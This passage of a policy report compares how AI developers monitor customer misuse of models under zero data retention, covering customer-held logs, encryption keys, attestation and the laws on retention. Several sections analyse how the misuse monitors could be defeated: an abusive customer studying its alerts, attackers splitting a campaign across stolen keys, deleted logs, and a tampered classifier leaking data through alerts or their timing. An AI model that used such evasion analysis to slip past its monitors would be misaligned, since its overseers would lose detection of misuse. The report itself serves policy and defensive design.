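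| What the customer receives | Full alert | Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| What the developer receives | Category and severity | Unclear for Safety Cases |
| Who can act on an alert | OpenAI and the customer | The customer |
| Where customers can use it | Eligible API and enterprise accounts | Anthropic's own platform, including through AWS; Bedrock; Google Cloud; later Microsoft Foundry |

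Neither announcement gives the retention period in days. The most likely figure is 30 days, because Anthropic's documentation still describes 30-day retention as a requirement for its Covered Models and AWS plans to store this traffic for up to 30 days. But The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies, which could be shorter. A seven-day period would have covered only part of the month-long hacktivist campaign that used stolen keys, so the contract should state a minimum.

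### How customer-managed keys work

OpenAI already offers customer-managed keys for stored content through a feature called Enterprise Key Management. OpenAI generates a data key that encrypts the content, and the customer keeps a master key that encrypts the data key in a key service at AWS, Google or Microsoft. In this kind of arrangement, the supplier's systems can't read the content until the customer's key service decrypts the data key.

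The bank can therefore refuse access, and its key service can record each request for the key. But the bank can't see what OpenAI's software does with the text once the software has the key. The software has to decrypt a prompt to check whether it is dangerous, so the readable text is briefly in the memory of a machine that the bank may not control.

### What buyers asked for

Anthropic's rule had annoyed large customers. The Wall Street Journal interpreted OpenAI's August preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web. The Next Web also cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the preview's early testers. In June, Databricks had endorsed Anthropic's stricter safeguards, while Microsoft had limited its own employees' use of Fable 5.

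Anthropic announced EFS thirteen days after OpenAI's preview, but it must have started the work before that preview, because it had already consulted more than 100 customers, including Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa. According to Anthropic, the large US banks took part through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), whose members include the security chiefs of Citi, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and other big banks. Eight ARC members helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what data automated review could access, and when, if ever, a person could look at it.

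These customers accepted monitoring in principle, since banks already watch their own staff for insider threats, but many objected to outsiders reading the results. Anthropic reports that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and that customers already have people trained and cleared to handle them. EFS therefore sends flags to the customer's reviewers. In its endorsement, Wells Fargo says that it keeps the logs under its own keys "while Anthropic operates the detection".

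The consultation covered confidentiality thoroughly, but everyone Anthropic names as a participant was a buyer or business partner. The people most exposed to a missed attack are often outside the customer's organisation. For example, if someone uses a bank's stolen key to attack a hospital, the hospital's patients are at risk. Anthropic's announcement includes no estimate of how many attacks EFS would catch compared with a log that Anthropic holds and its investigators can read.

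### What customers give up

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the bank pays its cloud provider for storage and for each time the monitor reads the data. If an average loan file and summary total 20 kilobytes, 30 days of traffic comes to about 6 gigabytes, which costs very little to store. Staff will probably cost more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself.

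The bank also loses some features under EFS. According to Anthropic, the API rejects new batches of queued requests, so the bank would have to send its loan files individually. Anthropic's service for hosted agents doesn't run sessions. If the bank uses its own encryption key, it also can't make a Covered Model return answers in a fixed data format.

Customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate choices. A bank that turns on only customer storage would have its log in its own account but might still allow Anthropic's employees to read flagged conversations. A reviewer who sees "EFS: yes" on a questionnaire should ask which of the three the bank's supplier has turned on.

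### What Anthropic learns

In August, before Anthropic announced EFS, Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research said in an interview that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert (reported in Chinese in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). With EFS, the customer apparently holds both, so Anthropic seems to have gone further than OpenAI.

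Anthropic probably keeps some information. If its usual zero data retention (ZDR) terms apply to EFS, it still has the real-time classifiers' results and would know how often a bank's account had triggered them. It might not know that the slower analysis had linked 40 other requests into a campaign.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's staff see Safety Cases. According to Anthropic's announcement, flags go "directly to the customer", but Anthropic's systems must at least handle any case that a customer fetches through its API. A case contains no conversation text, so the customer would lose little privacy if Anthropic saw one.

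Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged conversations could undo much of the design if it covers EFS customers. It may cover them, because Anthropic's documentation applies the exception "even with ZDR" and elsewhere treats EFS as a form of ZDR. That would be hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's report that Anthropic keeps no copies. A bank's lawyers should get a written answer from Anthropic before relying on either the documentation or the report.

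Anthropic will also learn less about new attacks. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't use EFS conversations to train models or even classifiers, which its June promise had seemed to allow. If attackers use a new technique against EFS customers, Anthropic may have to discover it elsewhere or persuade a victim to share the evidence.

### Stolen credentials at an honest customer

Customer-held monitoring should work best when a thief uses the key of an honest customer, such as a bank. The bank wants to stop the thief, can cancel the key immediately, and can read the thief's conversations in its own log. It also knows things that Anthropic doesn't, such as whether its own security testers were working on the day the classifier flagged a series of requests about breaking into servers. An outside reviewer might need several emails to find that out.

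The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. If EFS had raised an alert on the second day and the victim had responded on the third, the thieves would have lost most of those three weeks. But an alert helps only if somebody reads it. A large bank has a security team on duty all night, while a small clinic might not see the Safety Case until Monday. With Private Safety Processing, if the alert were severe enough, OpenAI could suspend the account in the meantime.

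A thief who has stolen administrator access to the bank's cloud account, rather than just its Claude key, could also delete the logged conversations or switch off the alerts. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping the log in a separate account with different credentials.

### A customer that is itself the abuser

EFS sends its warning, the Safety Case, to the customer. If the customer is the attacker, they could ignore it or study it to learn which behaviour the monitor had noticed. For example, the owner of a security firm might use Claude to break into companies that never hired the firm. The firm's reviewers work for the owner, so nobody who receives the Safety Case has a reason to act on it.

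Anthropic's real-time classifiers can still block individual requests and give it grounds to suspend the firm, but they are weakest against the divided campaigns that EFS is meant to catch. Sending Anthropic a category and severity, as OpenAI's design does for OpenAI, would close much of this gap without revealing any conversations.

Anthropic also screens customers. According to its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, organisations must complete a form so that Anthropic can confirm they are eligible. A large, regulated bank is unlikely to be a front for a criminal gang, and the two undergraduates in GTG-10007 would have had difficulty qualifying. Screening is less effective against a dishonest employee, but the employer usually wants to know about such misuse.

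Anthropic is working on extending EFS to software companies that resell Claude inside their own products, which would increase the risk. Cognition, which makes AI software engineers, says that under EFS its customers' data and identities "never leave our side". If one of those customers is an attacker, Cognition has to investigate, because Anthropic may know only that something happened in Cognition's account.

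OpenAI can suspend an abusive customer without the customer's cooperation, but it has to decide on very little evidence. Two customers might both trigger a "cyber, high severity" flag, one while attacking a hospital and the other while testing the hospital's defences at its request. OpenAI can ask for an explanation, but a refusal to share logs is weak evidence of guilt. An attacker would probably refuse, but so might a law firm whose logs contain privileged documents. OpenAI could ask a suspicious customer to let a cleared outside reviewer read only the flagged conversations, without either of them giving the text to OpenAI.

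### One campaign across many customers

An attacker who rotates between stolen keys poses the hardest problem, because each victim holds only part of the evidence. In the earlier hypothetical, 2% of harmless requests and 6% of a campaign's requests were flagged, and an account set off an alarm at 10 flags. Suppose 20 honest customers each send 200 requests, and an attacker uses their stolen keys to add 10 requests to each account.

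Each customer's average rises from 4 flags to 4.6, and its chance of an alarm rises from about 0.8% to 2%. The chance that at least one of the 20 gets an alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0195)²⁰ ≈ 33%.

This is less useful than it sounds, because the chance of an alarm would be about 15% even without an attack. A customer that did get an alarm would find a few odd requests in its own log and no sign that 19 other companies had the same problem.

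Adding up the customers' flags doesn't help much either. The 20 accounts together would produce an average of 80 flags without the campaign and 92 with it, but even without the campaign the total would reach 92 or more about one time in ten. To spot the campaign, the monitor has to link particular requests from different customers. A real monitor reads the content and should do much better than a tally, but only if it can compare what it finds across customers.

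Anthropic says its monitoring works "across time and accounts" but doesn't specify whether the accounts can belong to different customers. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks it wants to detect. Category and severity alone wouldn't be enough to detect such coordination, because many unrelated customers will trigger the same category on the same day.

A developer could link some of these requests through information outside the conversations, such as the network address, which it normally sees because it has to answer the request. If requests from one address use keys belonging to 20 companies, that is suspicious whatever the prompts contain. However, competent attackers hide their addresses.

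The developer could also send out patterns for the monitor to search for in customers' logs. Suppose one victim shares the thief's conversations, and the developer sees that the thief used an unusual malware server. The developer can add that server's address to the monitor, which then searches every customer's log for it. No other customer has to reveal anything unless the search finds a match. This works only if at least one victim notices the attack and is willing to share, and it covers only the conversations that customers still have.

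### Withdrawn keys and deleted logs

A customer can stop the monitoring by withdrawing its key, and might have good reason to, such as a suspected break-in at the developer. OpenAI warns that, under its existing key management, data encrypted with a customer's key can't be read without it, and that a customer who abandons the feature leaves its old data "permanently inaccessible". Private Safety Processing would presumably face the same limit for content that OpenAI stores under a customer's keys. OpenAI would keep any categories and severities it had already received, but it couldn't search the log again with a better classifier.

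Deletion causes the same loss, whether an honest bank deletes its log after seven days to limit what a thief could steal or a dishonest customer deletes one conversation. If the monitor has already analysed the material, deletion destroys only the evidence behind an alert, but otherwise an attack may go unnoticed.

A developer can make access to the model depend on the customer keeping the log. Anthropic's API already rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations that haven't enabled the required retention, and a similar check could block the bank's requests if its storage stopped accepting data or its key stopped working. This would give customers a strong incentive to keep the log. But even a minor storage fault would then cause an outage, so a bank would want a grace period of perhaps a few hours.

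That check wouldn't reveal whether the customer had deleted an old record. The developer could detect a deletion by keeping a cryptographic hash of each exchange, a short fingerprint that changes if the text is altered. At 32 bytes each, hashes of the bank's 300,000 monthly exchanges would fill less than 10 megabytes. Anthropic already treats one feature that briefly keeps such hashes as eligible for ZDR. The developer could use a hash to prove that a record is missing or altered, but not to restore the record. If the customer agreed to give up some control, the cloud provider's storage could instead prevent deletion for 30 days.

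### Software that can still read the log

*Anthropic's Zero Data Retention*, a blog post by MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, objects that even when customers store their own data under EFS, Anthropic "still reads it". This is fair if "reads" includes automated analysis. CX Today quotes Anthropic's launch page as saying that EFS gives customers "complete privacy", which is too strong because the system exists to examine their conversations.

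Both companies respond that their software can access the content but their staff can't. OpenAI's personnel have no copy of the customer's keys and don't see the content even when the system flags it. Under EFS, according to Pogorelec, only automated safety systems can access conversations on the provider's side. These limits prevent a curious employee from browsing a bank's loan files. They also satisfy a rule about which people may read a document, but may not satisfy a client's instruction that no supplier may process it for any other purpose.

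Other risks remain. An engineer who can change the monitoring software might make it copy text elsewhere. Intruders might do the same, and Dragos' canary study found attackers copying prompts as the prompts reached a host, before any storage rule could apply. A court couldn't make OpenAI hand over readable text from a log it has no keys to decrypt, but the court might order the customer to produce the log or order OpenAI to change how its software handles future requests.

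There are also exceptions for human review, such as OpenAI's manual checks of suspected child abuse images. ARC and Anthropic discussed under what conditions a person could look at customer data, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't list any such conditions.

A customer can check part of this itself, because its cloud account can log each time the monitor opens the stored data or uses the key. If Anthropic's systems normally read the bank's stored data once an hour and suddenly read all of it twice on a Sunday night, the bank can ask why. The bank still can't see what happened to the text afterwards.

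Gogia considers the architecture feasible, since security companies have worked with derived signals for decades, but thinks verification is the difficult part. Neither company's announcement cites an independent audit of its system. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, which could explain the design but wouldn't be an independent test. An audit would need to check whether anything other than the approved software can read the content, and measure how much misuse the monitor finds. Auditors could partly test access by planting secrets in prompts, as Dragos did. To measure detection, they could run simulated attacks through consenting customers' accounts and compare the results with those from a log that the developer can read in full.

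### What confidential computing could verify

Confidential computing processes data without letting the machine's owner see it. The processor runs a program in a protected, encrypted area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. With remote attestation, the processor also signs a report identifying the program it has loaded, and a customer can check this report from outside the machine.

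Applied to the bank's log, the process could work like this:

1. An auditor inspects the monitoring program, confirms that it sends out only alerts, and publishes the program's hash.
2. The developer starts the program in a protected area, and the processor signs a report containing its hash.
3. The bank's key service compares the two hashes. If they match, it releases the key to that program and nothing else.
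4. The program decrypts the log, analyses it, and sends an alert if necessary.

If an engineer changed the program to copy loan files elsewhere, its hash would change and the bank's key service would not release the key. The bank would no longer have to rely on a promise about what the developer's staff do.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and can provide better guarantees than policy alone. Tetali calls this an open area and lists unresolved problems with trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates. OpenAI's announcement of Private Safety Processing doesn't mention confidential computing or attestation, so the product may not use them.

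A misuse monitor has to change often, but every new version has a new hash, and the bank could be without monitoring while it waits for an auditor to approve it. Publishing the whole program would also show attackers what it looks for. A developer could avoid both problems by splitting the program in two. The auditor would approve a small outer part that controls what leaves the protected area, and the developer could update the classifier inside it without new approval and without publishing it.

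The outer part could then limit leaks even if somebody tampered with the classifier. If an alert can carry one of 20 categories and one of five severities, it has 100 possible values and can convey at most about 6.6 bits. A random 40-character password drawn from 64 characters contains 240 bits, so a malicious classifier would need at least 37 alerts to leak one password, and the bank would probably notice that many false alarms. A classifier could also encode information in the timing of its alerts, but the outer part could hinder this by sending them at fixed times.

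If the monitor ran in the bank's own cloud account, attestation could also prove to Anthropic that the bank hadn't replaced it with a program that never raises an alert. The bank could still give the monitor an incomplete log, so Anthropic would need the hashes of the original exchanges as well.

Attestation has limits that no update procedure would fix. It identifies the program but doesn't show whether the program detects attacks well. Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors by attaching equipment to the machine. Attestation also covers only the systems that use it. The model has to read the bank's loan files to summarise them, so if the developer protects the monitor but runs the model on ordinary servers, an intruder on those servers can still copy every file.

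## Laws that already require logs

Customer-held monitoring works only if customers keep a log, and the law already requires many of them to keep one. US securities brokers have to preserve business messages for years, and the EU's AI Act will require logs from AI systems in sensitive uses such as credit scoring to be kept for at least six months. Customers usually keep these records, like those required by HIPAA's audit controls and the logging standards for federal systems, for themselves and their regulators, so the model's developer can't search them for misuse. The clearest exception is the US law on child abuse images, which requires online services to preserve what they report.

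| Law | Who keeps the record | What | How long | Who may read it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokerage firm | Business communications | At least 3 years | The firm and securities regulators | Supervising the firm |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Automatic event logs under its control | At least 6 months | The provider, and authorities on request | Tracing risks and faults |
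| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Organisation that uses the system | The same logs, if under its control | At least 6 months | The organisation and its supervisors | Watching how the system works |
| 18 U.S.C. 2258A | Online service that reports child abuse material | Contents of the report | 1 year | Employees who need access, and police | Investigating child abuse |

### What brokers must keep

When an adviser at a US brokerage firm emails a client a bond recommendation drafted by a model, the firm must keep the email for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. This requirement comes from Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. The rule covers all communications relating to the firm's "business as such", including internal memos.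 Firms must keep some other records, such as ledgers, for at least six years. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, also sets a six-year default in *4511. General Requirements* for records that its rules require but for which they don't specify a retention period.

The firm must either store electronic records in a form that nobody can erase or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. It must also be ready to give the records to regulators immediately. If another company holds the records, that company must give the SEC a written undertaking that the records belong to the firm and that it will help regulators get them, or at least not obstruct their access.

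An AI developer's safety log would be a poor substitute for this archive, because the developer would probably have to sign an undertaking and keep the log for about three years instead of the usual 30 days. A firm can more easily copy prompts and answers into its own archive as employees use the model, and still have zero data retention (ZDR) with the developer.

The archive can miss the misuse that worries developers most. A thief who used the firm's stolen API key from another computer would send requests straight to the developer, so the requests might never reach the archive. The firm's supervisors also look for different problems, such as misleading advice to clients. One part of Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts for 18 months or be able to reproduce them. This resembles misuse monitoring, but the reports don't cover what the firm's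 staff ask a model.

### Whether a prompt is a record

The email to the client clearly counts as a record, since FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or a machine wrote them. The prompts and drafts behind it are harder to classify. FINRA's *Books and Records* lists emails, text messages and chat messages among the communications that firms must keep, but a chat with a model has only one human participant.

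Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* gives arguments for and against the view that firms must keep prompts and responses as records. One argument against is that typing a prompt resembles giving a command to a spreadsheet, which nobody treats as correspondence. Some prompts may also fall outside a firm's "business as such", for example if they concern its compliance policies. The arguments for are that the exchange looks like a conversation and that regulators can use it to see how the firm reached a decision. In their example, a compliance officer uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a defective procedure and keeps neither the prompts nor the answers.

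They also suggest that a prompt may be an indirect communication with the AI company's employees, some of whom review inputs for safety. If so, the case for treating prompts as records would be stronger when the developer uses human review and weaker under ZDR. The prompts' value as evidence is a better reason to keep them, since it would be odd for a broker's duties to depend on its supplier's review policy.

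Neither the SEC nor FINRA has settled whether firms must keep AI prompts and outputs. FINRA's *GenAI* describes its rules as technologically neutral and suggests that firms monitor prompts and outputs, which "may include storing prompt and output logs" for accountability and troubleshooting. This advice creates no new duty, but past penalties give firms reason to be cautious about records. *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today’s Communications Practices*, from the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, counts more than 90 SEC settlements over recordkeeping failures, with penalties above $2.2 billion. Diamond and Sheridan think large penalties over AI prompts are unlikely under the SEC's current leadership, but they advise cautious firms to allow only approved tools that preserve both prompts and outputs.

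As a result, financial companies tend to keep records, which is the opposite of the habit that made ZDR popular. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) reports that 44% of the firms surveyed had not permanently deleted messages they had decided they didn't need to keep. Large firms reported keeping 28 million communications on a typical weekday, or about 7 billion a year, although SIFMA's letter puts the annual figure at over a trillion. The surveys were small and informal, and SIFMA was using them to argue for narrower rules. Still, a financial company can insist that its AI supplier store nothing while keeping almost everything itself. It may have good reasons to distrust the supplier's storage, but it can't argue that no copy of a prompt should exist.

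The SEC may narrow the rule. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had two recordkeeping proposals on its agenda for October, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". SIFMA wants the SEC to remove the phrase, exempt AI-generated transcripts, and require firms to keep internal messages only when they pass between people. That last change would probably exempt most employees' exchanges with a model.

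### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Suppose a European bank uses Claude to build a system that scores loan applicants. The AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, check the system after its release and monitor how it operates.

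The record of an "event" need not include a prompt. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The bank's record of an event might show only which version of the system scored an application, when, and whether an employee overrode the score. The bank could decide it also needs the prompt and answer, because the score alone may not explain why the system treated an applicant badly.

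Under Article 19, the system's provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override the retention period in both articles. National authorities can obtain the provider's logs with a reasoned request.

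In this example, the bank is both provider and deployer because it built the system and uses it under its own name. Anthropic supplies the model inside the system, so Article 19 doesn't require Anthropic to keep the bank's prompts. If a developer instead sold a finished high-risk product, such as a tool for ranking job applicants, and ran it on its own servers, it would have to keep that product's event logs. The Act still wouldn't give the developer a general right to search those logs for attackers.

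None of these duties applies yet, so a buyer who mentions AI Act logging in a contract today is preparing for a future one. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new date for systems like the bank's is 2 December 2027. That date applies to Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which contain all three logging articles. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* notes that AI systems built into regulated products as safety components have until 2 August 2028.

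### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code published in July 2025. The code's signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

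Developers that follow this chapter must monitor their models after release to learn whether the risks are still acceptable. The code lists possible methods, such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, searching public forums and known malware for signs of the model, and gathering information about breaches of its usage rules. The list also includes "privacy-preserving logging" of inputs and outputs.

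This is the closest EU law comes to endorsing a safety log held by the developer. But the code gives logging only as an example, so a developer could comply without storing every prompt. The code also sets no retention period for prompts. Customer-held monitoring would fit the term "privacy-preserving" at least as well as Anthropic's 30-day rule.

The code is firmer about serious incidents, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers must track and report these incidents and keep the related documentation for at least five years. If a group like GTG-10007 used a model to shut down a European hospital, that documentation could include any prompts the developer hadn't already deleted. According to ComplexDiscovery, the omnibus kept the August 2026 date for oversight of general-purpose models, including full enforcement by the AI Office, the European Commission's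 AI regulator.

### Would a 30-day log pass the GDPR?

Under the GDPR, however, a company may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and may keep it only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). It also needs a legal basis for using the data. Once the AI Act requires the bank to keep logs, the bank can rely on that legal obligation. A developer that compares all its customers' prompts to find attackers has no such obligation, so it would usually have to rely on its "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f). The bank will therefore find it easier to justify keeping a log for six months than the developer will to justify keeping one for 30 days.

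The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains the test in draft guidelines from 2024. The developer must have a real and lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people in the data must not outweigh that interest.

The GDPR's preamble recognises protecting networks and information systems as a legitimate interest, and the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models gives better threat detection as an example. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a website operator could have a legitimate interest in storing visitors' IP addresses to keep its sites working.

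The same court was stricter with Meta in 2023, holding that a private company can't, in principle, justify processing data by its wish to help the police detect crimes, because that aim is unrelated to its business. A developer would therefore be wise to justify its log as a way to protect its service and customers. Detecting API key thefts like those in Anthropic's threat report fits that purpose well. Searching loan files for signs of a biological weapons project fits it less well, even though the danger is much greater.

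Necessity is harder to show, because the developer has to explain why a less intrusive method wouldn't work about as well. Evidence of attacks spread over many requests supports storing some data, but Anthropic's newer product lets it monitor logs that customers hold, which weakens its case for storing the text itself. A regulator could ask why Anthropic needs its own copy from any customer eligible for that product.

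Thirty days is short compared with the six months to a year that the French privacy regulator, CNIL, recommended in 2021 for logs of users' actions on computer systems. But those logs mainly record who did what, while a prompt log contains the material users submit, such as a loan file.

The developer's interests must also be weighed against those of the loan applicants, who may never have heard of it and can't easily expect it to store their financial information. Automatic deletion, a ban on training and a small group of reviewers who see only flagged material all help the developer's case. Anthropic promised versions of each in June. The developer would also have to make sure applicants learn about the monitoring, probably through the bank's privacy notice. Applicants could object, and the developer would then need compelling grounds to continue.

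Health data is the most serious obstacle. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing it unless one of its specific exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not among them. In the Meta case, the court also held that this ban covers a dataset collected in bulk if it contains even one sensitive item that the company can't separate out during collection. The ban would plainly affect a European hospital's prompts, and it might affect a bank's too, because a loan file can mention that the applicant missed payments during an illness.

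A 30-day log of ordinary business data could probably pass if the developer used it only for security, justified the period, used software for most of the review and deleted whatever the software didn't flag. A log that includes health data would need additional legal grounds, such as a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The developer could instead monitor a hospital's account on the hospital's instructions and rely on the hospital's legal basis, but that wouldn't cover comparisons with other customers. None of these opinions and rulings deals with AI prompts kept to catch misuse, so a regulator could still decide differently.

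In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the package containing this change was still going through the EU's legislative process on 1 July, after disagreement delayed a vote. The change would help a developer show that it has a legitimate interest, but probably not that it needs to keep every user's prompts for 30 days.

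### Child abuse images under zero retention

US law on child sexual abuse material already makes buyers accept an exception to ZDR. Under section 2258A of Title 18, an online service that gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* records that in May 2024 Congress extended the time a service must preserve reported material from 90 days to a year. Congress also raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest services.

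Under ZDR, OpenAI keeps flagged images before anyone has confirmed what they show. This goes slightly beyond the statute's plain wording, which requires a report only once the service knows of an apparent offence. OpenAI would find it hard to make accurate reports without keeping the images, because a classifier can mistake an innocent family photograph for abuse.

Buyers have several reasons to tolerate this. Possessing the material is a crime, so no honest customer needs the supplier to delete it unseen. The exception affects very few requests, and a buyer can't avoid the reporting duty by choosing another American supplier. Congress also requires services to store the files securely and restrict access to them, according to PolicyRisk. The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* protects services from most lawsuits and criminal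 charges over reporting and preserving the material, which removes a reason for a supplier's lawyers to resist.

The law doesn't require services to look for the material. This protects privacy, and also prosecutions, because the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a statute forced a company to search everyone's messages, a defendant could argue that the company was acting for the police without a warrant. In *United States v. Richardson* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected that argument about the internet company AOL, partly because the law then in force required AOL to report what it found but not to scan. Defendants could make the same argument if a law ordered AI developers to search every prompt for cyberattacks.

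### How far the precedent reaches

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* shows what the duty involves in practice. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports between January and June 2026. About 84% came from hash matching, in which software compares an uploaded image's digital fingerprint with those of images already identified as abuse. Another 13% came from a classifier that looks for new abuse images. Only 193 reports, about 1%, concerned other exploitation, such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child.

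Most AI misuse resembles that last group. A request to scan a server for weaknesses is legal if the server's owner hired the person asking, and a list of known fingerprints can't show whether the owner did. Companies also often make mistakes when they judge behaviour. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons in the same six months, and overturned about 42,000 of the 398,000 bans that users appealed. Those figures cover much more than cyberattacks, but they show why a customer might accept automatic storage of a matched image and still want a say before a reviewer reads its security team's conversations.

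In 2024 Congress extended the reporting law to cover more behaviour, adding child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors to the offences that services must report. Evidence of either may consist entirely of messages. Reporting is still optional when the facts suggest only that an offence may be planned or imminent. Developers trying to stop a cyberattack before it succeeds usually have only that kind of evidence.

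The precedent therefore supports a narrow exception well, one in which a supplier keeps what its classifiers flag and lets a few people read it. OpenAI's Safety Retention works much like this, although it is based on a contract and covers conduct that may turn out to be legal. The precedent supports storing every customer's prompts for 30 days much less. An abuse image is illegal from the moment it arrives, so the service can save it and delete everything else. In a slow attack, however, the developer may not learn that the first request mattered until it sees the fortieth, and under zero data retention (ZDR) it has already deleted the first 39.

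## How procurement rules could allow or require safety logging

Congress would have to amend the child abuse reporting law for that law to cover slow cyberattacks. Most other obstacles to safety logging are easier to change, because an agency, a standards body or the parties to a contract can act without Congress.

| Regime | What it restricts or requires | Source | Who could change it | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
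| HIPAA | Limits the purposes for which a supplier may use patient data | Statute, applied through contracts | HHS; the hospital and supplier | Guidance or a new rule; BAA wording |
| FedRAMP | Limits which systems and staff may handle federal data | Certification | FedRAMP and NIST | A new indicator or control overlay |
| GSA's draft clause | Limits storage, reading and reuse of government data | Contract | GSA; an agency's contracting officer | A revised clause; a written exception |
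| GDPR | Limits the purpose, amount and length of storage | Statute | EU lawmakers; privacy regulators | An amendment; guidelines or a code of conduct |
| EU AI Act | Will require event logs from high-risk systems | Statute | EU lawmakers | An amendment |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Requires brokers to keep business messages | Regulation under a statute | SEC | An amended rule |
| Child abuse reporting law | Requires services to preserve what they report | Statute | Congress | An amendment |
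| SOC 2 and ISO standards | Hold suppliers to their own policies | Certification | AICPA and ISO; the supplier | Revised criteria; a new commitment to customers |
| ZDR and cloud platform terms | Limit who may store and read prompts | Contract | Developer, host and customer | Renegotiation |
| Vendor questionnaires | Determine what buyers ask about | Habit | Cloud Security Alliance, Shared Assessments, buyers | New questions |
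| White House Accord | Asks six companies to hire outside auditors | Voluntary promise | The six companies and the White House | The companies' own control standards |

Trade groups and campaigners have already proposed a few of the changes below. The rest are new suggestions, labelled as such.

### Naming safety monitoring in health contracts

A new suggestion is for HHS to publish guidance on whether misuse detection counts as a supplier's "proper management and administration", a purpose that HIPAA permits but doesn't define. HHS used guidance this way in 2016, when it told cloud companies that they count as business associates even if they store only encrypted patient data and don't have the key. Guidance is also quicker than formal rulemaking, which has already delayed the new Security Rule to July 2027, but a later administration could withdraw the guidance just as quickly.

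The guidance would also need to specify whether a supplier may compare a hospital's prompts with other customers' prompts. HIPAA already lets a supplier combine several health organisations' data to analyse their operations, which might cover comparing two hospitals' prompts but wouldn't cover comparing a hospital's prompts with a bank's.

Hospitals and developers don't have to wait for HHS to make their contracts clearer. A business associate agreement (BAA) could include this wording, also a new suggestion:

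> The supplier may use protected health information to detect and investigate misuse of the service that threatens serious harm. The supplier will delete content within 30 days unless its systems have flagged it, and only approved staff may read flagged content.

A small clinic that can't edit the developer's standard agreement would need the developer to include this wording. The wording would establish what the two companies have agreed to, but HHS could still decide that HIPAA doesn't permit what they agreed to.

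### Changing the federal rules

A supplier can pass a FedRAMP assessment without looking for misuse of its model. FedRAMP could add a security indicator for AI services, such as "The provider regularly tests whether it can detect misuse spread across many requests." This is a new suggestion, but it fits the newer 20x route, where a Class C supplier needs at least two automated checks per indicator and six months of results.

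For the first check, the supplier could send a harmful prompt from a test account every day and confirm that the monitor records it. For the second, it could run a weekly simulated attack split into innocent-looking requests, for a total of 26 attacks in six months. If the monitor caught 20 of them, its measured detection rate would be 77%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 89%. Daily attacks would narrow that range to about six percentage points on either side of the measured rate.

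FedRAMP could probably add such an indicator within months. According to its changelog, it requested comments on its audit controls and several other groups of controls on 19 March 2026 and published the initial outcome on 16 June.

NIST could do something similar for the older Rev5 route with an overlay, which adapts its catalogue of controls to a particular kind of system. In August 2025, it published a concept paper for a series of overlays on securing AI systems. A new suggestion is that one of these overlays should add model misuse to the "inappropriate or unusual activity" that suppliers must look for under control AU-6. The addition would still apply after Rev5 certification ends, because agencies also use NIST's catalogue for their own systems.

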